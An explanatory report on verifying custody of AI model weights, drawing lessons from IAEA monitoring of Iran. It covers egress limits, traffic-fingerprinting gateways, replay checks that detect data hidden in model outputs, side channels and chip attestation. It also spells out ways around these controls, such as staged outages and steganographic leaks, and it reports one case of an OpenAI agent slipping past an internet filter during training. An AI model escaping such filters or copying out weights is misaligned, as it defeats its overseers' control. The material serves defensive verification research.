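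In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that, as a result, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore".

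Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, where they had counted more than 20,000 installed centrifuges before June 2025. But only continuous monitoring of the workshops could have shown how many others Iran had made. Without it, a later count would cover only the centrifuges that Iran chose to present.

The agency regularly inspected Iran's stock of enriched uranium until Israel attacked the country on June 13, 2025. The United States joined the attacks, which lasted until June 24. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. Grossi said this could be enough for up to ten bombs (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile*, 2025).

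Iran told the agency on June 12 that it intended to open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day and they never inspected the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

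In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void ten weeks later. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports that in February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, and that Iran refused the agency's request to check the stock there. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

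By June 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency reported that it couldn't verify the size of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges or whether enrichment had stopped. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

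In its report of November 13, the agency said only that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. It also did not know the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran maintained that normal inspections were impossible while the United States threatened further attacks.

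### What a new count can recover

The agency said that it could not restore the record of Iran's centrifuge production, but that the loss of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", which implies that inspectors could still do something about it. Iran would have to report where the uranium is and let inspectors measure it. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg before the attacks, so they have a good figure to compare with a new measurement. If the attacks scattered or buried some of the uranium, the comparison will be slow, expensive and perhaps incomplete.

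The same distinction applies to an AI cluster. After a gap in the camera record, inspectors can recover information about things that still exist and are hard to duplicate, but not about activity that only the cameras would have recorded.

| | What a new count can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | How much is present | Where any missing material went |
| Centrifuges | How many the host presents | How many it made and hid |
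| AI chips | Which of the listed chips are present | What they computed during the gap |
| Model weights | That the file is present and unchanged | Whether anyone copied it |

For the chips, inspectors would repeat much of the first inventory and replace the seals. This might stop the cluster for several days, but afterward the verifier would know almost as much about the hardware as it did before the record broke.

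Recounting the weights after a gap in monitoring achieves very little, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Before the gap, the host could claim that no copy had left since monitoring began, but afterwards it would have to show that no copy exists anywhere. Georgia Tech warns that later access to nuclear material won't necessarily clarify what happened during a gap. The problem is worse for weights, because inspecting the cluster can't clarify it at all.

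### What a protocol for gaps could require

The Cairo procedures show the disadvantage of negotiating after the record has broken, when the two sides trust each other least. A host and verifier could instead agree on how to handle a break before monitoring starts.

The first step would be to install duplicate sensors, each with its own battery and storage, wherever a single failure would leave a gap. Copies of the recordings should leave the site promptly, encrypted if necessary, so that the host can't withhold months of images as Iran did.

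They would also need to agree on a maximum outage. A sensible limit depends on how much data someone could copy in that time:

data exposed = copying speed × length of the outage

The table applies this to a 1 TB model, with round figures for the speeds.

| Means of copying | Speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Data exposed in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory card | 0.1 GB/s | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1 GB |
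| One portable drive | 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 10 GB |
| Eight portable drives at once | 8 GB/s | 2 minutes | 80 GB |
| One 100-gigabit cable | 12.5 GB/s | 80 seconds | 125 GB |

The agreement should limit the total length of outages over the life of the model, as well as the length of each one, because a host could copy the file in pieces. Seventeen one-minute outages would be enough to copy the whole model to a single portable drive. The agreement could allow a longer total if the ports were blocked and their seals were intact afterwards.

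Nested boundaries can make some gaps in the record recoverable. Suppose the cameras in a hall fail for an hour, but those at the building's only exit keep working and no data leaves by the network. Any copy made in that hour is still in the building. Guards can stop people and equipment from leaving until inspectors have searched them, checked the drives against the inventory and erased any storage that should be empty. If the exit was also unwatched, a copy could be anywhere, so inspectors have no way to search for it.

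In that case the safest rule is to assume that someone made a copy. The verifier wouldn't have to accuse the host of cheating, but both sides would stop relying on the claim that no copy has left. The verifier would then put more effort into accounting for chips and watching for signs that someone is using the model. The rule gives an honest host a reason to maintain the equipment well. But a host that wants a hidden copy could stage a power cut and lose little unless the agreement attached a real penalty, such as a temporary limit on how the host could use its cluster. If that penalty were too harsh, it would punish honest hosts for faulty equipment.

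The host could then try to limit the damage by replacing keys. If somebody opened a camera, the host must replace its signing key, because anyone who extracted the key could forge images. Encrypting the model weights again with a new key doesn't protect a copy that someone has already taken, because that copy still opens with the old key. If the old key never left its protected hardware, destroying every instance of it makes the stolen copy useless. If someone copied that key too, or copied the weights in readable form, the new key protects only later versions of the model.

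The protocol also needs a rule for gaps that the verifier's side causes. In Iran, military attacks stopped the inspections, and Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks. A rival that bombed a data center to stop an AI project would lose its means of knowing where the weights were and give the host a reason to refuse new inspections. The parties could agree that a neutral inspectorate would return within a fixed number of days after any attack, and that the host would report at once on what had survived. Iran was already obliged to provide such a report, but the agency was still waiting for it a year after the first attacks.

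## Limiting and recording what leaves by the network

Guards can search people for hidden drives, but a copy of the weights can also leave through the cables that the cluster needs for its ordinary work. How long that takes depends on the speed of the connection:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, which gives the following times.

| Speed | Time to send 1 TB |
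|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years |

A verifier therefore doesn't have to stop every leak. If it can limit total leakage to about a kilobit per second, the model will be obsolete long before anyone has a full copy. But that limit doesn't protect small secrets such as encryption keys. A 32-byte key takes a quarter of a second to send at that speed, and a host that already keeps an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere needs only the key to read them.

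### Limits on outgoing data

Egress is data leaving the monitored boundary, and an egress limit caps how much may leave in a given time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI developer Anthropic uses such limits, citing the company's May 2025 announcement of stricter security. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic. The limit has to apply to the whole site rather than to each server, because 10,000 servers could each send a ten-thousandth of the model weights.

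The limit can be lower for a cluster that only trains models, because it doesn't have to send answers to customers. At 1 megabit per second, its staff could still send out about 11 GB of logs and messages a day, but sending out a copy of the model would take three months.

A cluster that serves customers needs to send far more data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation could produce 200 million tokens per second. Services that send answers word by word typically wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so the cluster would send 40 GB per second. A limit set at that level would let a 1 TB model be sent out in 25 seconds. Even if the host stripped the formatting and sent only the text, at about 5 bytes per token, a limit lowered to match would let the model be sent out in about 17 minutes.

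Some sites also filter outgoing traffic by destination, but such filters can fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past one during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Egress limits protect an owner against thieves by slowing the transfer of model weights, which gives the owner's security team days or weeks to notice the theft and cut the connection. If the host itself wants to copy the weights out, its security team won't intervene, and the staff who manage the limiter can raise the limit or connect a cable that bypasses it. A verifier could rely on the limit only if it had inspected and sealed the device, traced every cable and measured the traffic for itself. The easiest limiter to inspect would be a link whose hardware can't run faster than the limit, because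 it has no setting for the host to change.

Delay also hurts a thief more than a host. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A host that wants a backup in case a rival destroys its cluster can wait, as long as the model stays in service.

### A gateway that fingerprints the traffic

A busy cluster needs a fast link, so the verifier has to know what the link carried. Cankaya and colleagues propose routing all outside links through a gateway that would record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, without showing the verifier the contents. A large site would probably need many gateways, perhaps one for each group of a few thousand chips.

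Data travels in packets, each with a header that works like an address label. A packet on its way out would go through these steps:

1. The packet reaches the gateway before the data center encrypts it for the internet, so the gateway handles readable data.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have filled in freely. It sets some to zero and gives others random values.
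3. The warden holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message.
4. A processor computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets.
5. The hash goes to the verifier over a separate optical fiber, and the packets continue to the customer.

The random values in step 2 can't come from one side alone, because whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Fixed values would be unsafe too, since outsiders who could predict them might hijack a connection. The host and the verifier therefore each pick a number and hand over its hash, and only then reveal the numbers. The gateway combines them:

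shared number = host's number XOR verifier's number

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each has committed to its number before seeing the other's. The two sides would prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand so that packets don't have to wait for them. The warden also keeps a table of the original header values, using roughly 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.

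The host needs to know that the verifier's hash processor sends out only hashes. A passive splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, gives the host a copy of everything on the verifier's fiber. The host recomputes the hashes from its own records and compares them. It also controls when the hashes are transmitted, so the processor can't signal to the verifier by sending one early or late. The verifier uses its own splitter to check that the host hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

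A verifier might still try to read the traffic by guessing its contents and comparing hashes. If each hash covered a single token, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities, so a computer could hash them all in advance and look up the answer. A specialized chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second could try 5 × 10^20 combinations in a month, enough to guess about seven tokens of ordinary text. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or computing each hash over many packets; 100 packets per hash would make guessing infeasible.

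### Calling up the record in a closed room

The verifier learns nothing from the hashes until it asks the host to explain some of them, so the host has to keep the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how a later challenge would work. Naci Cankaya, the lead author of the gateway paper, also wrote this draft, so it isn't independent support for the design.

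The verifier picks some of the recorded hashes and sends its choice over a one-way link into a closed room inside the host's data center. The host supplies the matching data, with a list identifying each item, such as a customer's question or the model's answer. Computers in the room hash the data again and compare the results with the record. They then run the declared model on the question to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Several computers do this work in parallel without relying on one another, and nothing leaves the room unless their results agree. If everything matches, the verifier may learn only that the chosen hashes passed.

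If the host can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the model gives a different answer, the host may have described the work falsely, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers in the room disagree, the disagreement has to be investigated. The verifier's computer could cause a disagreement on purpose, which would leak one bit of information each time, so the two sides need to agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

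Random challenges would catch a crude copy with fairly little computing. If the host sent its weights in place of customer answers, the 1 TB would take up 25 seconds of a full day's traffic at 40 GB per second, or about 0.03%. The sampling arithmetic used for seals gives 10,000 random challenges a day about a 94% chance of hitting at least one piece of the copy. If each challenge covered 100 tokens, the cluster would have needed only 5 milliseconds to generate all the text being checked, though the computers in the room would also have to process the questions. Spreading the copy over a year wouldn't help the host, because daily challenges would still sample the same share of it.

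For custody, the drawback is that the challenge comes after the data has left, when the verifier can no longer undo the copying. Rinberg and colleagues suggest two stricter rules. The gateway could let a message leave only if it answered an incoming request, and it could hold each answer until a separate computer had checked it. The second rule would delay every customer and require checking all the traffic instead of a sample.

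### What the gateway would cost and what it leaves out

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a year of traffic from 100,000 chips, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They base their prices on 28 TB hard drives at €500 each.

| | Who keeps it | Amount | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outgoing data | Host | 1,260,000 TB | €22.5 million |
| Hashes, one per packet | Verifier | 200,000 TB | about €3.6 million |
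| Hashes, one per 100 packets | Verifier | 2,000 TB | about €36,000 |

The host's drives would cost less than 1% as much as the data center. According to the paper, developing a demonstration gateway would probably cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time.

Nobody has built the complete gateway. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the cluster in the team's example would send 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other groups have built the main components separately. Researchers have run an active warden at 100 gigabits per second on a programmable network switch, and stock exchanges use taps to keep a timestamped record of trading. According to the working draft, nobody has built a warden into fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with than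 reprogrammable ones.

The design covers text answers to customers, which are easy to check by running the model again. Data centers also send software updates, maintenance sessions, file transfers and readings such as chip temperatures. A temperature reading can't be checked this way, so the agreement would have to limit how much of this other traffic may leave. The working draft lists the actual mix of traffic at AI data centers as an open question, and its cost estimate holds only if total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the customer traffic.

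The design doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, which matters less for custody because weights have to go out.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data could still get out. A host could fake a hardware failure partway through an answer and encode a little information in its timing. A cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day, and each could convey at most 13 bits, so the total would be roughly a kilobit a day. At that rate, leaking a 1 TB model would take 22 million years, but leaking a 32-byte key would take only about six hours. The model's own answers could carry far more, about 40 megabits per second, which is enough to leak a copy of the model in 2.3 days.

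### Checking answers by running the model again

A model's answers can hide data because a model can phrase a reply in many acceptable ways. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem showing that, if ordinary cryptography works, some scheme can evade any practical inspection of the output and carry nearly as much data as the randomness allows. The verifier therefore has to remove the randomness rather than rely on inspecting the answers.

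Computers generate these random choices from a seed. Someone who knows the seed, the model and the question can work out which token the software should have picked at every step. If the recorded answer contains a different token, something interfered with the choice.

Checking an answer is three to five times faster than writing it on the same hardware, because the checking computer can process the question and the finished answer together in one pass, whereas the cluster has to write the answer one token at a time. A computer that checked every answer would therefore need roughly a fifth to a third of the capacity that the cluster used to write them.

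Honest answers don't always match, however, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, every run that had reached that point continued with the same token. With a Llama model on the team's own computers, the figure was 99.8%.

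The checker has to accept these near-ties, and this leaves a host some room to choose. The team bounds how much data that choice could carry:

most bits per token = log2(number of tokens the checker would accept)

If the checker would accept only one token at a position, the host has no choice and can't send any hidden data there. With two acceptable tokens, it can send at most one bit. If one position in ten has two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the host can send at most 0.1 bits per token on average, whatever hiding method it uses.

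The team tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 questions. For each token, the checker estimates the probability that an honest system with that seed would produce it. If the estimate is too low, the checker looks at how highly the model ranked the token before the random choice. A highly ranked token counts as suspicious and a low-ranked one as dangerous. For the largest model, a host trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which slows a leak more than 200-fold.

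According to the paper, the check would increase the time needed to copy out a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days. That assumes 1 TB of traffic a day, the figure in one of the paper's charts. Elsewhere the paper gives "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. At that rate the copy would take eight days without the check, so only the terabyte figure fits the one-day estimate.

The 40 megabits per second in the gateway paper comes from the same 0.5%. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can carry 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is a little under 0.1 bits. A cluster of 200,000 chips generating 400 million tokens per second could therefore leak 40 megabits per second even with the check in place. The check slows the leak by the same factor in both papers, but the larger cluster has so much more traffic that the model could leak in days instead of months. A verifier would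 need to limit the amount of traffic as well as check it.

The bound also depends on how many near-ties the questions produce. The team measured it with ordinary questions and says it is unclear how much higher it would be for questions chosen to produce many near-ties. Many commercial services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text. The checker would have to reproduce that process too, and some versions of it would make more tokens acceptable. The check can't detect distillation at all, because the answers are genuine.

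### False alarms

The paper is also inconsistent about how often the checker flags an honest token. Its summary gives a rate below 10^-2, or 1%, while its list of results gives 10^-2 %, or 0.01%. At 1%, a 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average. At 0.01%, there would be about one false flag in every twenty such answers, which is still many for a service that writes thousands of answers per second.

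Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the operator to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the strictest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. They used four models and followed each stream of answers for 250 responses. The rule raised an alarm on 98% of honest streams for one model and on all of them for the other three. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the paper by Rinberg and colleagues.

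This is what we would expect at the lower error rate of 0.01%. The honest test answers contained 52,000 to 112,000 tokens per model, so about five to eleven tokens would be falsely flagged for each model. Anyone monitoring for months would see alarms even if nothing was wrong.

The team's alternative adds up weak evidence across many answers. It relies on the fact that honest mismatches mostly happen at near-ties, so a mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is more suspicious. The test starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

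new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, based on an earlier period when the system was known to be honest. The test sets λ, the size of its bet, using only past answers. With q at 10% and λ at 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The full test runs seven versions with different definitions of a near-tie and averages their scores.

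If the host is honest, the score behaves like the winnings of a gambler whose bets are at best fair, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The risk that the estimates of q are too low adds another 0.5%, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the experiments, no honest stream raised one.

How well the test detects leaks depends on whether the party hiding the data knows the seed. A party that doesn't know the seed can't tell which mismatches will look innocent, and the test caught every leak in this case, typically within 6 to 14 answers. The table shows how often the test caught leaks within 250 answers when the party knew the seed.

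| Model | Slowest leak tested, bits per token | Detected | Fastest leak tested, bits per token | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 | 0% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, which made leaks harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. On a cluster generating 400 million tokens per second, the 0.03 bits per token that the test missed on the last model would add up to 12 megabits per second, enough to send 1 TB in under eight days.

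A verifier could examine far more than 250 answers, but that would help only if the leak made suspicious mismatches more common than q. The team set q from only 125 answers per model, so it had to allow a wide margin. Calibrating on more answers would narrow the margin and might expose some of the leaks that this test missed.

Both detection papers assume an honest owner whose servers a thief has taken over. The owner keeps the logs, chooses at random which answers to check and runs the checking computer. If the owner is the suspect, the gateway's hashes could replace the logs, and the verifier could choose the sample. The seed is a harder problem, because a host that runs the cluster would normally see it, and the test performs worst against someone who knows the seed. A host that could also choose the seed would have even more freedom. The two sides could generate seeds jointly, as they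 do for packet headers, and a sealed device could keep them from the host until it had picked each token. The calibration also needs a period when the system is known to be running honestly. A suspicious rival won't take the host's word for that, but it might accept a calibration done in the closed room on the same kind of hardware and software.

### The dispute over exact replay

These statistical tests would be unnecessary if the checker could reproduce every answer exactly. Each question would then have only one acceptable answer, and a single mismatch would be evidence of a fault or cheating. The working draft's method for reproducing answers relies on the same records inspectors would use to match a registered model with its answers. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay with a program that imitates the arithmetic of an AI chip, but only for a small model, and he hasn't optimized the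 program for speed.

A reader of the draft objected that exact replay requires every layer of software to behave identically each time, from the math libraries to the links between chips. A single component that behaved differently would break the replay, and any update could introduce one. Some vendors don't let others change their software. The reader expected the restrictions to slow honest work so much that developers would move serious projects to unmonitored hardware.

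Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results if the conditions stay the same. In his tests on different hardware, results varied only where parallel operations could finish in a different order. He also pointed to DeepSeek, which has published software that gives the same answer however many requests the chips process together. Developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. The reader then conceded the point for running models but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and is harder to check by sampling.

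The experiments with repeated questions are consistent with both positions. 4o-mini's answers diverged at 5% of points on a commercial service where nobody had arranged for exact replay. Llama's diverged at only 0.2% under controlled conditions, which shows how much of the divergence such control can remove. For custody, the agreement on running models matters most, because customer answers are the largest channel out of a cluster that serves the public. A cluster used only for training could instead have a very low limit on outgoing data.

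### Training across several sites

A low limit is impossible if several data centers train one model together, because they must repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, over cables that cross open country. The gateway paper doesn't cover this case. When a reader asked whether the working draft would have to forbid such training, Cankaya called it a tricky exception. He expects single sites to grow large enough that the main phase of training won't need to be spread across several.

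One proposal, for use if a host insists, is to treat each site separately and have the verifier tap the fibers between sites at random, so that the host can't predict which fiber is being watched. This would save storage, but it suits verifying training better than protecting weights, because a fast link could carry the whole model while the verifier was watching a different fiber.

The reader suggested comparing hashes, so that everything leaving one monitored site would have to match something arriving at another. Matching hashes would show that the data had arrived unchanged, but the host could still have copied it by putting a splitter on the cable between the sites, as the verifier does at the gateway. To prevent that, the two sides would have to guard the whole cable or encrypt the traffic with keys that the host couldn't use alone. Moving a finished model to another data center raises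 the same problem, though the host could instead send it on a sealed drive under escort.

### Radio, power lines and sound

A gateway can monitor only what passes through its cables. Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and causes small fluctuations in the power supply. Security agencies have long worried that spies could read secrets from such signals. In custody verification, the host controls the equipment, so the verifier has to stop the host's own machines from signaling to an outside receiver. Cankaya and colleagues compare this to an insider threat.

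The verifier can't eliminate these signals, but it can make them too weak to carry much. For any such channel, a standard formula gives the highest possible data rate:

bits per second = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A radio channel 1 megahertz wide can carry at most about 1.4 kilobits per second if the signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise. Sending a 1 TB model at that rate would take more than 170 years. The host could send it faster with a stronger signal, but the verifier's sensors would then be more likely to detect it.

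The verifier can weaken a leaked signal with metal enclosures and filters on the power lines, or drown it out by transmitting noise. According to the working draft, holding leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. The sensors in the hall would be able to send the verifier only an alarm, so that they didn't leak other data themselves.

Most of this protection still has to be developed for AI data centers. Rooms built to military standards keep signals in, but building large halls this way is too expensive and slow. Manufacturers also assemble and test the best power filters largely by hand. The draft proposes jamming that does not block the verifier's sensors, but nobody has yet demonstrated this in hardware for this purpose. It also proposes trials in which specialists try to run undeclared work on a monitored cluster and get the results out.

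The closed room needs stricter protection than the hall because the verifier controls its computers, which handle the host's weights and customers' data. Even a few leaked bits could matter to the host. But the room might hold only three racks, which would be much easier to shield to military standards than a hall with thousands of servers.

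## Having the machines attest what they run

The gateway and the closed room let the verifier check what has left the cluster. To check what is running inside, the verifier can use signed reports from the cluster's own chips. Many server processors and AI chips already have the necessary parts, so attestation needs little new equipment. But the chips belong to the host, and in 2025 researchers forged such reports with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

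### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation depends on a secret number that the manufacturer builds into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from this number, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check that a signature came from a genuine processor, as long as the private key never leaves it.

When a technician switches on the server, a small program built into the chip runs first. It computes the hash of the next program, adds that hash to a record, and only then starts the program. Each program does the same for the one after it, through the firmware (the basic software that operates the hardware) and up to the operating system. The record never gets longer, because the chip combines each new hash with what is already there:

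new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs start, changes the final record. An altered program can't erase its own entry, because the program before it has already made that entry.

To request a report, the verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the challenge and the record together, and the verifier makes four checks:

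1. The certificate comes from the manufacturer, which has not withdrawn it.
2. The signature matches the public key in the certificate.
3. The challenge is the one the verifier just sent, so the report isn't an old one.
4. The record matches the value for approved software.

For the last check, the verifier needs a list of approved values, which the manufacturer or the software's publisher normally supplies. If the verifier doesn't trust that source, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides start an approved copy of the software together in a protected environment and note the record it produces. The first program to run is harder to check because no earlier program can measure it. Inspectors may have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds it.

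An attestation report also describes only the server's state at startup. A host could start the approved software for the check and later restart the server with something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to detect this, including a counter in the chip that advances whenever unapproved software runs, randomly timed challenges with short deadlines, and electricity meters. Sending random challenges from outside requires a live connection, which an isolated site may not allow. In that case, the verifier could send them from its own sealed device in the hall.

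### Confidential computing on AI chips

An AI server contains ordinary processors (CPUs) that direct several AI chips, so the verifier needs reports from both. Manufacturers sell this combination as confidential computing, which runs software in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current example. Intel's version, TDX, protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the owner's software never holds. Nvidia's version extends this protection to the AI chips by encrypting their links to the CPU and to each other. A remote party checks the Intel and Nvidia reports together, and the AI chips release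 the session keys only if both reports are valid. Model weights, questions and answers then stay protected throughout the server.

Manufacturers designed this kind of attestation for customers who rent servers from a cloud company and don't want the company to read their data. In custody verification, the host takes the place of the cloud company.

The protected area has grown quickly. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described an early release from Nvidia that covered only one server at a time. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, and says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that it runs nearly as fast as it would without encryption. These are the vendor's own claims, but if they hold, a model too large for one server could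 run entirely within the protected area. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have about 1,400 racks and 150,000 processors that could each sign a report, and software could check all the reports every day.

### What a report can show about a model

The startup record covers programs, but model weights are data that a program loads later. The approved program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the report. Intel's report format leaves 64 bytes for the program to fill, which is enough for a 32-byte challenge and a 32-byte hash. If the hash matches the one inspectors registered at the first inventory, the verifier has evidence that this machine loaded the registered file rather than just storing it.

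*PAL*M* (2026) applies the idea to properties of large models, using Intel's TDX and Nvidia's H100. It assumes that the processors work as their makers describe, and it does not cover physical attacks, including swapping AI chips.

The verifier has to read the approved program as well as match its hash. If the program contains no function for writing out readable weights, a genuine report is evidence that the machine won't export them while that program runs. The table applies this to the five custody claims.

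| Claim | What a genuine report adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All declared hardware is here | A listed chip has just signed a challenge | Where the chip is |
| Nobody has modified it | The approved software started | Physical changes |
| These are the same weights | The program loaded the registered file | What other machines have loaded |
| No copy has left since monitoring began | The program can't export readable weights | Other software, and other ways out |
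| No copy exists anywhere else | Nothing | Everything outside the machine |

The last row follows from the earlier comparison of two hosts with identical clusters. Their chips would sign the same reports even if one host had hidden a copy.

### Apple's public software log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, shows how attestation works in a service with many users. It uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. Apple publishes a hash of every software release for these servers in a log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers attesting that they run software in the log can read it. Apple also lets outside researchers examine the software and pays rewards for serious flaws.

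Apple could still write software that kept users' data, but the phones would not use it unless Apple put it in the log, where researchers could find it. A log shared by host and verifier would work similarly. Both governments and any neutral inspectorate would see the same list of approved software, so nobody could persuade one inspector to accept a special version without the others noticing.

Apple supplements signed reports with physical checks. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, seals the server, activates a tamper switch, and checks the hardware again when it reaches the data center. An outside observer monitors the process. But Apple also designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the service. Phone users may accept Apple in all these roles, but a rival government that suspected the company would not.

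### Signed records of each workload

A treaty might require a record of everything a cluster has computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes workload certificates, in which the chips sign a statement of how they produced a result. A certificate could show that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that a training run used particular code and data.

The host would first declare whether a job was training a model or running one, and which parts of memory would hold the weights and other data. The system software would then check the declaration against the code and the data moving through the chips. A host could disguise weights as something harmless, so searching the outputs for a file of weights wouldn't be enough. Recognizing disguised weights and data is an open research problem.

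Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on simpler versions, according to Petrie and Aarne. In these, the hardware keys of the CPU and the AI chip sign a list of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs whatever code or data the machine loads later. An auditor with the complete logs can check that the machine ran what its owner claims. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model without exposing it or the test questions.

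A certificate can be genuine and still mislead if the host destroys others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each chip keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, so that a missing one leaves a gap. The chips could also record how long each job took. The verifier would compare the total with the time available:

unexplained time = chips × hours − chip-hours on certificates − recorded idle time

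A cluster of 4,000 chips has 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. One eight-chip server running a hidden job all month would use 5,760 of them, or 0.2%. The accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.2% to expose that server, but they could easily reveal a large secret training run.

The host could also connect chips without this software to a monitored cluster and use them for unrecorded work. To prevent this, every chip could require a valid certificate from the others before exchanging data with them, or the CPU in charge could list every chip it uses. The host could still run other software on machines outside the cluster, which no certificate would cover.

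### A separate processor for the checks

Chip designers often have to choose between speed and security, and customers mostly pay for speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the checks to the guarantee processor, the small second chip inside the secure enclosure described earlier. It would sit between the AI chips and the outside world, where it could read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about the work. For example, it might sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without giving the exact figure.

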